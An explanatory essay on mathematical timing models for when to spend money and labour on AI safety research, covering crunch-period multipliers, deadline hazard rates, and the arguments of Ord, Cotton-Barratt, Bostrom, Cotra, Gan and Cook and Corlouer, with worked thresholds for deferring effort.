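# Modelling a late crunch period in AI safety research: when should safety work wait for better tools?

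## What timing models are and why late effort might count for more

A timing model is a mathematical model of how to spread a limited amount of work over the years before an event whose date nobody knows. In AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, the event is the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Funders and researchers use timing models to think about how much safety research to pay for now and how much to save for later. If a year of research achieved the same amount no matter when it was done, waiting would mostly add a risk of being too late. But research done shortly before transformative AI arrives may achieve more per unit of effort than research done today, which would be a reason to save some of the effort for later.

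### The parts of a timing model

The deadline is the unknown date when transformative AI arrives, after which further safety research no longer helps. A planner, who may represent one foundation or a whole field, decides how much of a fixed total of effort to spend each year until then. Spending more within a single year usually brings diminishing returns, because the planner funds the best people and projects first. Modellers write the year's output as spending to the power η, where the returns exponent η is below one. At η = 0.5, four times the money buys twice the research. Each year's output adds to the research stock R, the accumulated safety knowledge that is still relevant at the deadline, and a success function converts R into a probability that the arrival goes well.

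Timing models represent the unknown deadline with a hazard rate, the chance that the deadline falls in a given year if it has not fallen already. A constant hazard rate of 10% a year, for example, gives a 41% chance that the deadline falls within five years. In the simplest models the planner gets no warning, but a 2022 spending model adds a "fire alarm", a signal from which a funder learns exactly how long remains.

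The crunch period is the stretch shortly before the deadline when safety effort is assumed to be unusually productive. The late multiplier k is the number of units of present-day research that one unit of effort produces in that period. Deferral means saving effort or money now to use in that period. It helps only if the crunch period occurs, people notice it, and those who deferred can still act in it. The usable-window probability q is the chance that all three conditions hold.

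Suppose that the field has a research stock of four units and that a planner has four more units of effort to place. The deadline falls at the end of this year with probability one half. Otherwise it falls at the end of next year, and next year is then the crunch period. Let the chance of a good outcome be log₂(R)/10, so that every doubling of the stock adds ten percentage points, and leave η out. The chances of a good outcome, in per cent, are:

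| Schedule | Deadline this year | Deadline next year, k = 1 | Deadline next year, k = 3 | Average, k = 1 | Average, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All effort now | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Half now, half next year | 25.8 | 30 | 35.8 | 27.9 | 30.8 |
| All effort next year | 20 | 30 | 40 | 25 | 30 |

Here q is one half, because the deferred effort meets a crunch period only if the deadline holds off until next year. Without a late gain, waiting loses five points on average, because half the time the four units go unused. With k = 3, a planner who waits does as well as one who uses all the effort at once. A planner who splits the effort does slightly better than either, because the success function flattens as the stock grows, so a few units in each of the two cases are worth more than many units in one.

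### Three sources of a late gain

The multiplier k combines better information, more urgency and help from AI systems. Treating these separately is useful because any one of them may not materialise even if the others do.

Researchers close to the deadline can see what the dangerous systems look like and which problems nobody else is solving. Earlier researchers have to guess, and some of them will guess wrong. In a model, work based on a wrong guess doesn't count towards R. If one unit in five of today's research turns out to be relevant, and nearly all research in the crunch period does, then better information alone makes k about five.

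A government or company that ignored a safety proposal for years may adopt it once the danger is visible. Ajeya Cotra, a senior advisor at the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), said in a February 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that rival companies may be willing to coordinate for a while if society gets a clear warning that AI progress is about to accelerate sharply. But attention also brings in more people, so each additional researcher matters less. The gain is also limited because, on Cotra's account, an idea such as a treaty between the United States and China takes years to become something that decision-makers think of at all, so an urgent moment favours proposals already in circulation.

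The gain from AI systems comes from having them do part of the research. Cotra expects it to be largest once AI can automate AI research and development, because people can then use that ability to make the systems better at protective work too. She also expects it to be uneven across fields. Much safety research resembles ordinary machine-learning research, and her friends who do that work already report large speed-ups, while philosophy, negotiation and policy design may lag far behind. Using a single k for all safety work therefore ignores these differences, and a speed-up measured on coding tasks may not apply to treaty drafting.

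When the sources act on the same project, their effects multiply, so research that is twice as likely to be relevant and three times as fast gives k = 6. But the sources depend on different conditions. Information improves in most futures because time passes. Urgency depends on people noticing the danger, and the gain from AI systems depends on safety researchers having access to the best models.

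### Ord's account of early and late work

Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, set out the trade-off in 2014 for work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or some comparably permanent disaster. He imagined a researcher who thinks AI is the largest such risk and spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe. She may later learn that another risk mattered more, that a different part of the AI problem was the critical one, that mainstream AI researchers would have solved her problem anyway, or that policy work would have done more good. Ord called this nearsightedness, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and how to address it. Other things being equal, nearsightedness makes a unit of labour worth more the later it comes.

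Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at the time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, which means a k of more than ten. This figure is a judgement that isn't based on data, and by "later" he meant decades later, not in a last year or two. Because better tools are one of his reasons for the discount, the figure already includes some of the gain from them.

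Ord weighed nearsightedness against three effects that favour early work. Course setting means noticing that a movement is heading in the wrong direction and correcting it, which is worth more the further the movement still has to go. Self-improvement covers lasting gains in ability that take little effort to maintain, such as a degree, political influence or a lower chance that an organisation collapses. Growth turns labour now into more labour later. Money invested at a return of a few per cent buys about twice as much labour after two or three decades. Ord guessed that an early hour spent recruiting people to the cause might produce a hundred later hours, until the people who are easy to reach have joined. He warned that fast growth can also dilute a movement, change its values or make it more fragile.

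Of these effects, Ord was least sure about serial depth. Some research has to be done in order, just as the builders of a skyscraper have to finish one storey before they start the next, so extra workers at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord did not know how many years of lead time this requires, but the examples he knew from business suggested a couple at most.

He concluded that the coming decade should go to course setting, self-improvement and growth, and that most direct research on particular risks should come in the decades after. He allowed for some early direct research, but only for its side effects, such as testing whether a risk is credible, winning academic respectability, or keeping a movement from becoming too abstract to attract people.

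This advice relied on the forecasts available at the time. In a survey of 174 experts, the median respondent gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and the median among leading AI researchers was 2050, so Ord worked with a timeline of 25 to 35 years. In August 2026 he told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours that his own median for transformative AI was 2038 and that he could not rule out arrival within nine months. A 12-year timeline has much less room for a decade of preparation. He now recommends that governments both hedge against an early arrival and build institutions, treaties and technical approaches that may take many years.

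### Cotton-Barratt's reply: early deadlines get little work

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Ord's colleague Owen Cotton-Barratt answered that uncertainty about the deadline is a reason for direct research now. If the deadline comes early, few people will have had time to work on the problem, whereas a richer world will have had decades if it comes late. With diminishing returns, one more unit of work therefore does more good in the early case, and only people working today can supply it. In the small example above, adding one unit to a stock of four raises the chance of a good outcome by 3.2 points, compared with 1.7 points for a stock of eight. Ord accepted the point in a note added to his essay and granted that the effect can be large.

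How strong the effect is depends on the success function, and Cotton-Barratt assumed that success rises with the logarithm of effort. His reasoning is in an essay on problems of unknown difficulty. There Cotton-Barratt supposed that a problem has a threshold D: nothing short of D units of resources solves it, and D units solve it completely. Nobody knows D, often not even to within a factor of ten. He therefore spread the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. The chance that z units are enough is then

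P(z) = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x),

and the gain from one more unit is 1/(z · ln(y/x)). Every doubling of effort adds the same amount to the chance of success, and the value of the marginal unit falls in proportion to the total already spent. The success function of the small example is the case x = 1, y = 1,024.

The assumption fails when people know something about the difficulty. If part of a task is routine and certain to take 1,000 units, the first few hundred units achieve nothing. If a slow but sure method exists at 100,000 units, the probability has a spike there. Cotton-Barratt conceded that a curve that is flat everywhere on a logarithmic scale cannot add up to one, so he offered the rule as an approximation for the middle of the range.

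With this success function he compared two kinds of safety work: work aimed at human-level AI that comes soon, within 20 years, and work aimed at human-level AI that comes later, 20 to 70 years out. In his model of direct value, extra work today leaves everyone else's later work unchanged. The value of a unit is p × n / r, where p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant present work will prove to be, and r is the total work that the problem will receive before the deadline. He collected estimates of the ratios from researchers at the institute:

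- For the probability of "soon" over "later", eight people gave values from 0.17 to 1.7, with a median of 0.22.
- For the relevance of present work on "soon" over that on "later", five people gave 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3.
- For the total work on "later" over that on "soon", five people gave 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30.

The product of the medians is 0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3, so by this estimate extra work on early arrival is about three times as valuable, even though early arrival seemed much less likely.

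His model of growth makes the opposite assumption about later work. Research attracts further research, and the total grows exponentially, so someone who raises the work done so far by 1% raises the total by 1% at every later date. If success depends on the logarithm of total work, that 1% is worth the same whenever the deadline falls. The comparison then depends only on how much work has already been done on each problem, because a unit of work adds a larger percentage where less has been done. Five researchers estimated that "later" had received 1, 1.5, 3, 6.5 and 10 times as much work as "soon". Using the medians, work on "soon" is 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as valuable as work on "later", which makes work on "later" about 1.5 times as valuable.

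Cotton-Barratt built the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded only that neither kind of work is better by orders of magnitude, that work on later arrival is useful mainly for the further work it attracts, and that people may be neglecting early arrival. The estimates can hardly support stronger conclusions. In the direct-value model, combining the lowest answers to every question gives 0.12 and combining the highest gives 153, though this range exaggerates the disagreement because no one person gave all the extreme answers. He also warned that the results depend heavily on assuming logarithmic returns. If the value of a marginal unit fell only with the square root of the total, the factor of ten for total work would shrink to 3.2, and early and later arrival would tie.

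Anyone who reuses these models today has to replace the probabilities first. A median of 2038, such as Ord's, puts more than half of the probability inside the next 20 years, which raises the ratio of "soon" to "later" from 0.22 to above one. If the other medians stay the same, both models then favour work that prepares for early arrival.

### What people mean by "crunch time"

"Crunch time" is the title of the last chapter of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about machines far more intelligent than humans, and he used it to mean the time when he was writing. According to *Superintelligence 29*, the closing post of an online reading group on the book, Bostrom treated a discovery as making information available earlier than it otherwise would be. Having the information earlier matters a lot for questions about AI safety, but little for many questions in mathematics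 and philosophy, which later people or machines will be better equipped to answer. So Bostrom recommended deferring timeless problems and working promptly on urgent ones, along with doing strategic analysis and building a capable group of supporters.

The same post reports an objection from Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. Ng said he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, because the problem might come in hundreds of years and nobody could do productive work on it yet. One reader found this partly reasonable for technical research, but replied that overpopulation on Mars would be easy to notice, whereas the moment when safety research becomes tractable might pass unnoticed or come too late. In a timing model, this is a doubt about q.

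The phrase now refers to a future window. Cotra says it starts when AI has automated most AI research and development at the leading companies. Progress that would otherwise take ten years or more might then take one or two, and she treats 12 months from that point to uncontrollable superintelligence as a possible default. She proposes shifting as much AI labour as possible during that window from making better AI to protective work: making AI systems trustworthy, patching software and defending against engineered diseases. According to Cotra, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have some version of this in their safety plans.

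Cotra says the plan requires a period in which AI systems are capable enough to transform safety research but not yet too powerful to control. People have to see it coming, and it has to last at least six months or a year. The plan would fail if AI went from moderately general to superintelligent within days or weeks, or if the first systems to automate AI research were good at nothing else. She thinks it would most likely fail because of competitive pressure, which might lead a company with AI labour equivalent to 100,000 researchers to put only 100 of them on safety. She also said that people "absolutely shouldn't be waiting until crunch time to do anything at all".

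### Money can wait, a researcher's year cannot

A foundation can put a million dollars aside and spend it in five years. A researcher cannot put a year of work aside. If she does nothing in 2026, nobody has two of her in 2031. A model that lets a planner store "effort" without saying which kind therefore risks an error in favour of waiting. For money, the stock next year is

M(t+1) = (1 + i) × (M(t) − s(t)),

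where s is this year's spending and i the real return on investment. For labour, the planner can only choose how to use each year as it passes. If a share a of N researchers does direct research and the others recruit and train, the number next year is

N(t+1) = N(t) × (1 + g × (1 − a)),

where g is the number of new researchers that a full year of recruiting and training brings in. Deferred labour earns its return through g, and when g is small, setting research aside yields almost nothing later.

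Cotra and Wiblin discussed whether Open Philanthropy should save billions of dollars for the crunch period and spend them very quickly on AI labour. More than 80% of its grant money currently pays for human salaries. Saving the money is risky because the price of computing power could soar, or a company with a long lead might refuse to sell its best systems. To hedge against higher prices, Cotra suggested owning computing chips, or shares in firms such as Nvidia that gain when chip prices rise. She also noted that a foundation where each grant goes through two to four layers of approval would need a different procedure to spend a billion dollars within weeks.

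Safety researchers can carry labour forward by training people, enlarging the field or building tools. Ord observed that general-purpose resources like these suffer less from nearsightedness, because their holders can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* recommends, among other things, curating datasets for automating alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue what people intend. It also warns that abundant AI labour may make some current work obsolete. *We should try to automate AI safety work asap* distinguishes automating processes that humans have designed from automating research itself, including the invention of ideas. The first is often possible already and brings safety benefits at once, so it hardly counts as waiting. The second probably needs better systems than today's, and present work on it is preparation.

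Some work suits neither form of deferral. Stockpiles of protective equipment take years to build, and so does political agreement. Deep theory is also slow, even with unlimited AI labour. In Cotra's example, 100 AI systems search in parallel for an answer several insights away, and when one finds the first insight, all 100 have to start looking for the next.

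## Choosing the shape of the gain: a final window or a gradual rise

Anyone who builds a timing model has to decide when the late gain arrives and how large it is. One option is a window of fixed length that always ends at the deadline. Another is a gain that starts when AI systems reach some level of capability, which is probably also when they become more dangerous. A third is a gain that grows with time, so that research takes a little less work every month. The choice matters because a fixed window can make waiting look safe without any evidence that it is.

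### A window that always ends at the deadline

Let T be the deadline and L the length of the window in years. A unit of effort counts as k units if the planner spends it less than L years before T, as one unit if she spends it earlier, and as nothing if she spends it after T. With a one-year window, the productive year is 2029 if the deadline is at the end of 2029, and 2035 if the deadline is at the end of 2035.

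Suppose the planner can see the window open. She holds her unit until then and gets k for it. This plan works whatever the deadline, because an early deadline only brings the window forward, and if the window is already open she spends the unit today. Waiting is therefore at least as good as spending now for every k above one. The usable-window probability q equals one by construction, because every deadline comes with a window and the planner never misses it. A modeller who uses this set-up to argue that safety work should wait has already assumed most of the conclusion.

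Now suppose that she cannot see the window and has to choose a spending date t in advance. The unit is worth

P(T > t) + (k − 1) × P(t < T ≤ t + L),

and with a constant hazard rate λ this becomes

e^(−λt) × [1 + (k − 1) × (1 − e^(−λL))].

This formula and the unattributed worked figures below are original illustrations, not published results. The bracket does not contain t, so the value falls from the first day and the best date is today, however large k is. A hazard of 0.2 a year, as a continuous rate, means an 18% chance of a deadline within one year. With k = 5 and a one-year window, a unit spent now is worth 1.7 ordinary units, because the last year may already have begun. A unit spent three years from now is worth 0.95.

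Under a constant hazard, waiting helps only if the planner can recognise the window. Waiting without a signal can help only if the planner expects the hazard to rise. For example, someone who is sure that the deadline will not fall before 2030 can safely wait until 2029. In other cases the modeller should multiply k by an explicit q. The following sections cover how large k and q must be.

Even if a final window is certain to come, that is no reason for researchers to stop working now. *“Endgame safety” for AGI*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can), assumes that an endgame will come sooner or later. It objects to hurrying AI along so that the endgame research can start. It argues that hurrying amounts to having every alignment researcher hibernate for N years and then go back to work, which is strictly worse than having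 them work during those years as well as afterwards.

### A gain that starts at a level of capability

In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the gain depends on what AI can do. Phase 1 is the time before developers have a system that could be deployed as AGI. Safety researchers then work on precursors, without knowing which algorithms will matter, and make moderate progress. Phase 2 begins once the system exists. Researchers can probe it, run it under restrictions and use its abilities in their own work, and Bostrom expects a "safety windfall" as a result. He divides the phase into four stretches:

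- very rapid progress for weeks or months
- fast progress for about a year
- several years at roughly the Phase 1 pace, because the easy problems have gone
- very slow progress from then on

Here the gain is largest at the start and then fades, whereas a fixed window keeps it constant until the deadline. How long the gain lasts also depends on developers' decisions, because Phase 2 continues only while they hold back full deployment. If competition forces them to deploy at once, the gain never occurs.

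Bostrom finds that the best pause lasts months or a few years in many settings, and that in some scenarios developers should also hurry through Phase 1 to reach the windfall sooner. The endgame essay rejects similar reasoning and questions the need to hurry. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day, so he treats each year before a successful launch as a large loss. A planner who cares mainly about the chance that the arrival goes well has less reason than Bostrom to accept a shorter Phase 1.

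The same capability may also raise the hazard rate. Bostrom mentions new bioweapons, swarms of autonomous drones and a major war as possible results of systems just short of AGI. When he doubles the background death rate at the start of Phase 2, the best pauses become somewhat shorter. In a timing model the effect can be much larger. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 a year before the trigger and 1 a year after it. Once the trigger arrives, effort delayed by another year has a 37% chance of being in time, compared with 90% if the model keeps the hazard at 0.1. Raising k at the trigger without raising the hazard therefore overstates the value of late effort.

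Gan models rising danger in more detail. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, follows a laboratory that divides a growing stock of computing power ("compute") among customers, capability research and safety research. With capability F and safety knowledge S, the hazard of losing control of AI is

[state risk at F + step risk at F × speed of progress] × e^(−S).

State risk accumulates each month that a system of a given capability exists, and step risk is added with each advance to a stronger system. Knowledge scales down both, and adding ln 2 to S halves the hazard. Gan takes the numbers from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and they are judgements rather than estimates from data. The period modelled, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at nearly every cognitive task, takes 18 months at full speed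 and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe.

In a model with a single deadline, only the total research stock on that day matters, so a result from the last month counts as much as one from the first. In Gan's model, danger builds up throughout. Late research may be more productive, and its results have less time to go out of date, but knowledge gained in month 12 does nothing about the danger in months 1 to 11. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) concludes that a laboratory should use more of its safety compute early, relative to what it gives customers, unless safety productivity rises fast. Gan's baseline leaves out that exception, because it keeps the productivity of safety research flat while capability research becomes ten times as fast by the end of the period for the same compute.

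In Gan's model, it helps to delay capability work rather than safety work. Because compute quadruples in a year, a laboratory that starts its capability research a year late can follow the original path, one year behind, with an eighth of its compute instead of half. Gan's first paper applies this in a policy called learn-then-replay, in which the laboratory puts all its compute into safety research and then repeats the development path it would have followed. If safety research is just productive enough for the policy to work as intended, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, and the laboratory gives up 13% of the value of five years of customer services.

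### A price that falls with the calendar

The idea of waiting for a lower price comes from computing and space travel. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, asked when an astronomer with a fixed budget should buy a computer for a long calculation. They took Moore's law to mean that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If the calculation would take N months on today's machine, then waiting s months and buying a new one finishes it after

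s + N × 2^(−s/18) months.

If a calculation started now would take N months, waiting only delays the result when N is below 18/ln 2, or about 26 months, so astronomers should start these calculations at once. For a longer calculation, the best wait is 26 × ln(N/26) months, after which the calculation always takes about 26 months. For example, a calculation that would take 41.2 months now should wait a year, and it then finishes about three months sooner than if it had started immediately.

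The same formula applies to any project if the work it needs falls at a steady percentage rate. If that work halves every year, the break-even length is 1/ln 2 = 1.44 years. A three-year project should wait 1.44 × ln(3/1.44) = 1.06 years, and will finish 2.5 years from now.

Kennedy (2006), in *Interstellar Travel*, called the corresponding problem for spaceships an incentive trap, because nobody wants to leave if a faster ship will overtake them. Futility Closet's *The Incentive Trap* (2020) quotes his result for a journey of six light years. If growth continues at 1.4% a year, the best time to leave is in about 635 years, and the journey would then take 145 years. The best time to leave depends heavily on the growth rate. Over 211 years, from steam locomotives to the Voyager 1 probe, the top speed of human-made vehicles grew by about 4.7% a year. At that rate, waiting does not help once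 a traveller can make the journey in about 20 years.

These calculations assume that a traveller cannot change ships on the way and that an astronomer keeps the same computer until the job ends. But a safety researcher can usually switch to a better AI assistant in the middle of a project. If she starts the three-year project today and her tools improve continuously, doubling her speed every year, she finishes in 1.6 years. Waiting can then only delay the result, but it saves labour. If she starts a year from now, she finishes 2.0 years from today but works on the project for only 1.0 years instead of 1.6. So when she can upgrade her tools during the project, whether she should wait depends on whether she has something better to do in the meantime.

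### Comparing productivity growth with the hazard rate

When the deadline is uncertain, a single project is most likely to be done in time if it finishes as early as possible. At a hazard of 0.2 a year, the three-year project has a 55% chance of being done in time if the researcher starts now with tools she cannot change, 61% if she waits 1.06 years before starting, and 72% if she starts now and upgrades her tools as she goes.

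Storable effort, such as money, needs a different calculation. Write k(t) for the research that one unit buys at date t, with k(0) = 1. The unit helps only if the deadline has not passed, so its expected value is k(t) × P(T > t). With a constant hazard λ this is k(t) × e^(−λt), which stops rising when

k′(t)/k(t) = λ.

The left side is the growth rate of productivity. The planner should wait while productivity grows faster than the hazard rate and spend once its growth falls to that rate. If the stored money earns a real return i, she adds i to the left side. Bostrom credits a closely related rule to a 2021 model by Binder, in which the best time to launch a superintelligence is when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* describes the trade-off behind such a rule. Delay gives people time to make the system safer,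 but until it is launched they lack a possible defence against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and hostile AI.

As an example, let productivity rise towards ten times its present level, quickly at first and then more slowly, as

k(t) = 1 + 9 × (1 − e^(−t/2)).

The best spending dates are:

| Hazard rate per year | Best date, in years from now | Productivity at that date | Chance that the deadline comes first | Expected value, relative to a unit spent now |
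|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 29% | 5.9 |
| 0.2 | 2.3 | 7.1 | 37% | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 44% | 2.8 |
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 45% | 1.8 |

Some waiting is worthwhile unless the hazard exceeds 4.5 a year, when the expected remaining time is under three months. But waiting carries a large risk even when it is better on average. At a hazard of 0.2, a planner who follows the rule has a 37% chance of contributing nothing. That may be acceptable for a small donor in a large field, but a planner who controls most of the field's money should spread her spending, as in the earlier example with four units of effort.

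The best date also depends on how fast the gain arrives, and the wait is longest at intermediate speeds. If the hazard stays at 0.2 and the ceiling at tenfold, but half a year replaces the 2 in the exponent, the planner waits 1.1 years, because most of the gain comes quickly. With ten years she waits 3.0 years, and with forty only 0.5, because productivity hardly moves before the deadline becomes likely. Bostrom found the same pattern for launch dates, with the longest delays at intermediate-to-slow rates of safety progress.

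The rule fails if the gain has no ceiling. If the price of research halves every year for ever, productivity grows at a rate of ln 2 = 0.69, and at any constant hazard below 0.69 the planner never spends. At a hazard of 0.2, a unit held for ten years has an expected value of 139 present units, and a unit held for twenty has a higher one. *Simulations* (2012), an article about the pitfalls of computer simulation, repeats the waiting calculation and warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The model therefore needs a ceiling on productivity, a hazard that eventually rises, or both.

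### Time for others to adopt the results

Safety research helps only after someone uses it. *Postponing research can sometimes be the optimal decision*, a short essay on choosing research projects, covers the case where the date of use is known. People can then postpone a project without loss if they can wait for better research technology, do the project with it, and still finish before anyone needs the results. The essay's example is a five-year study of how to exploit the natural resources of Uranus, which nobody will be able to reach for a long time. A commenter added that once the research becomes easy, someone else will probably do it before the results are needed, so a person who does it today may overestimate the difference she makes.

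In safety research the date of use is uncertain. If others need ℓ years to adopt a result, effort spent at t counts only if the deadline falls after t + ℓ, and its value is k(t) × P(T > t + ℓ). How much this hurts late work depends on the shape of the gain:

- If the price falls with the calendar and the hazard is constant, the lead time multiplies the value of every spending date by e^(−λℓ), so the best date does not move. A one-year lead time at a hazard of 0.2 takes 18% off work done now and work done later alike.
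- If the gain sits in a fixed window, only the part of the window that leaves time for adoption is useful. Nine months of lead time reduce a one-year window to three months, and a lead time longer than the window removes the gain entirely.
- If a level of capability starts the gain and raises the hazard to 1 a year, late results have to survive their adoption period at that higher hazard. A fivefold gain shrinks to 3.0 with a six-month lead time and to 1.8 with a year.

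For proposals that need new laws, treaties or factories, a long adoption time can outweigh a large late multiplier. Fixes that a laboratory can apply to its own models within days lose much less by waiting.

### Delaying engineering-heavy safety research

Around the start of 2025, one technical safety researcher applied the wait calculation to his own field. He observed that AI agents could already do coding tasks that take machine-learning researchers up to two hours, and that progress on "soft" skills such as generating ideas was slower. He resolved not to start any bigger project that year without a clear reason for doing it now. As a rule of thumb, he suggested assuming that total coding time halves each year. On that assumption, substantial technical work might take a quarter of the engineering time in two years, so it makes sense for a researcher to write down why the work has to happen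 this year before starting it.

He tested the idea on five papers he had contributed to in 2024. He thought three were well timed: one that exposed a security weakness in commercial language models, a survey that other researchers use as a reference, and a study of how models refuse requests, which others had already built on. The other two seemed premature. One documented a competition in attacking and defending language models that were soon outdated, and he thought the same work could be done more cheaply in 2026, with more relevant results. The other was a 56-page paper on checking AI forecasters for consistency, which might have been better as a quick 15-page one. He concluded that half of the papers were mistimed, though he gave clear reasons against only two of the five. He also thought the work had made him a stronger researcher, a benefit he would have lost by waiting.

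The rule of thumb is the calendar case in which the time a project takes halves with each year of delay, so projects that would take less than 1.44 years today still finish soonest if they start now. That covers most research papers. His argument rests instead on having more ideas than he had time to try, so he could put off the ones that would soon take much less work. Putting them off also doesn't waste this year's labour, which can't be saved for later, because the researcher spends the year on something else.

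He listed several kinds of work that should not wait:

- security research that loses value with delay, such as finding a vulnerability before an attacker does
- work that unblocks the researcher or others on a problem they were going to tackle anyway
- projects that build important skills which will not soon become obsolete
- studies of current AI systems that bear on technical or policy debates already under way
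- demonstrations that introduce a research agenda and get others to work on it

The last two depend on ideas spreading among people, which takes time. He warned that when a deadline is near, they make sense only for researchers who can realistically reach the right audience.

His estimate covers only coding and deliberately leaves out the deadline. Including the deadline reduces the gain considerably. At a hazard of 0.2 a year, a project that consists entirely of coding is worth 2.7 times as much per unit of effort after a two-year delay. If only half of the project is coding and the rest takes as long as before, the project takes 62.5% of its original time and the figure drops to 1.07. Almost any lead time or loss of relevance would then favour starting the second project now.

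One commenter on the post asked whether the argument favours speeding up AI, because the sensible activity before the best launch date is work on better propulsion. Another took it as a case for preparing a final safety sprint just before people lose control of AI, but worried that researchers might overshoot the right moment without noticing. The harm from overshooting depends on the hazard. In the example with a constant hazard of 0.2 and a best date of 2.3 years, spending two years too late still gives 3.8 times the value of spending now, while spending two years too early gives 2.1 times. However, the chance of missing the deadline rises from 37% at the best date to 58% two years later. If the hazard jumps to 1 a year when capability reaches the trigger, spending one year too late loses 63% of the value, unless productivity is still growing fast enough to make up for it.

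## How large the late multiplier must be

Waiting has a drawback even when the crunch period is certain and foreseen, because a planner who waits has to spend a lot of money in a short time. To measure this drawback, suppose a planner knows the crunch period will begin in T_E years, last T_L years and end at the deadline. The usable-window probability q is then one. The shape of the success function doesn't affect her choice, because each schedule produces a known research stock R, and the schedule with the largest R gives the best chance of success. The derivation and thresholds below are original, not published results.

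### Without diminishing returns

Let G be the number of units that one saved unit has grown into by the crunch period, and let δ be the share of today's research that will still be relevant at the deadline. A unit spent today adds δ to R. A saved unit becomes G units, each of which produces k units of research, so it adds kG. The planner should therefore defer when

kG > δ.

If savings don't grow and research doesn't go out of date, she should save everything whenever k is above one. If money grows by 8.5% a year and research loses 3% of its relevance a year, then after five years G is 1.50 and δ is 0.86. She should then wait whenever k exceeds 0.57, so waiting is better even if late work is 40% less productive than work today.

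This rule makes waiting look easy to justify because it leaves out diminishing returns. It assumes that a planner can spend five years' money in six months, or even a week, without getting less for each unit spent.

### With diminishing returns

Under the returns exponent η, spending at a rate of s a year produces s^η units of research a year. Suppose that the planner spends at a steady rate s_E in the early years and s_L in the window. The research stock at the deadline is

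R = δ × T_E × s_E^η + k × T_L × s_L^η,

and her budget M limits her to

T_E × s_E + T_L × s_L / G = M,

because a unit spent in the window costs her only 1/G units today. At the best schedule, she gains nothing by moving another unit from one period to the other. An extra unit spent early adds δ × η × s_E^(η−1) to R. The same unit, saved, adds k × G × η × s_L^(η−1). Setting the two equal gives

s_L / s_E = (kG/δ)^(1/(1−η)).

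More than half of all spending belongs in the window only if T_L × s_L is larger than T_E × s_E, which means

k > (δ/G) × (T_E/T_L)^(1−η).

The formula needs values for η and for the length of the window. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, the spending model with the fire alarm, put η at 0.3 for research, with a 90% confidence interval from 0.1 to 0.6. At 0.3, doubling the spending buys 23% more research, and the best fifth of the spending produces about 60% of the output. They put the alarm period at half a year, with an interval from one month to two years, based on how far a less careful laboratory would trail a leader that had built AGI and was holding it back out of safety concerns. These values are Cook's own guesses, and he wrote that he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more".

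With five early years and G = δ = 1, k has to exceed these values before more than half of the money belongs in the window:

| Length of the window | η = 0.1 | η = 0.3 | η = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 40 | 18 | 5.1 |
| Six months | 7.9 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| One year | 4.3 | 3.1 | 1.9 |
| Two years | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

A short window needs a large multiplier because the money has to be spent faster. Spending the same amount in six months instead of five years means spending it ten times as fast. At η = 0.3, each unit then buys only a fifth as much, so it takes a multiplier of five to cancel the loss. At η = 0.1, extra money hardly helps, so k has to make up for almost the whole difference in time. Halving the window raises the threshold by 62% at η = 0.3.

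The threshold also falls as the window approaches, because less time remains for early work. For a six-month window at η = 0.3, the threshold is 5.0 with five years to go, 2.6 with two and 1.6 with one.

These figures apply when k multiplies the output of research. Better information works this way, but AI labour may not. If AI assistants act like additional researchers who pursue more projects at once, they enter the model as extra spending, which has diminishing returns. At η = 0.3, ten times as much effective effort then produces only about twice as much research, so a forecast that AI will multiply the available labour by ten would imply a k of about two. For k to reach five, each unit of money would have to buy about 215 times as much effort as it does today. At η = 0.6, where the threshold is 2.5, it would have to buy 4.6 times as much.

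### Growth of money and decay of research

Money that grows and research that goes out of date both favour waiting. Cook and Corlouer guessed that research loses 3% of its relevance a year, with an interval from 1% to 20%. They assumed that money grows at 20% a year at first and that this rate falls to 8.5%, about the historical return on shares in large American companies.

The 20% figure is a poor guide today. It came from growth in the wealth of donors linked to effective altruism, a movement that funds much AI safety work. More than half of that wealth belonged to the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed within three weeks of the model's publication. Without his $17 billion, growth since 2015 works out to about 6% a year on the same figures.

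Putting five years of 8.5% growth and 3% decay into the formula lowers the threshold for a six-month window from 5.0 to 2.9 at η = 0.3. This overstates the effect because it assumes the planner does all her early spending on the first day. She would instead spread it across the five years, increasing it as she went, so the average unit would give up less growth and its results would have less time to go out of date. If she can choose the best spending rate at every moment, the threshold is 3.8.

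| Growth of money per year | Decay of research per year | Threshold with five full years of growth and decay | Threshold with the best rate at every moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8.5% | 3% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| 20% | 3% | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| 8.5% | 12% | 1.8 | 3.1 |
| 8.5% | 20% | 1.2 | 2.6 |

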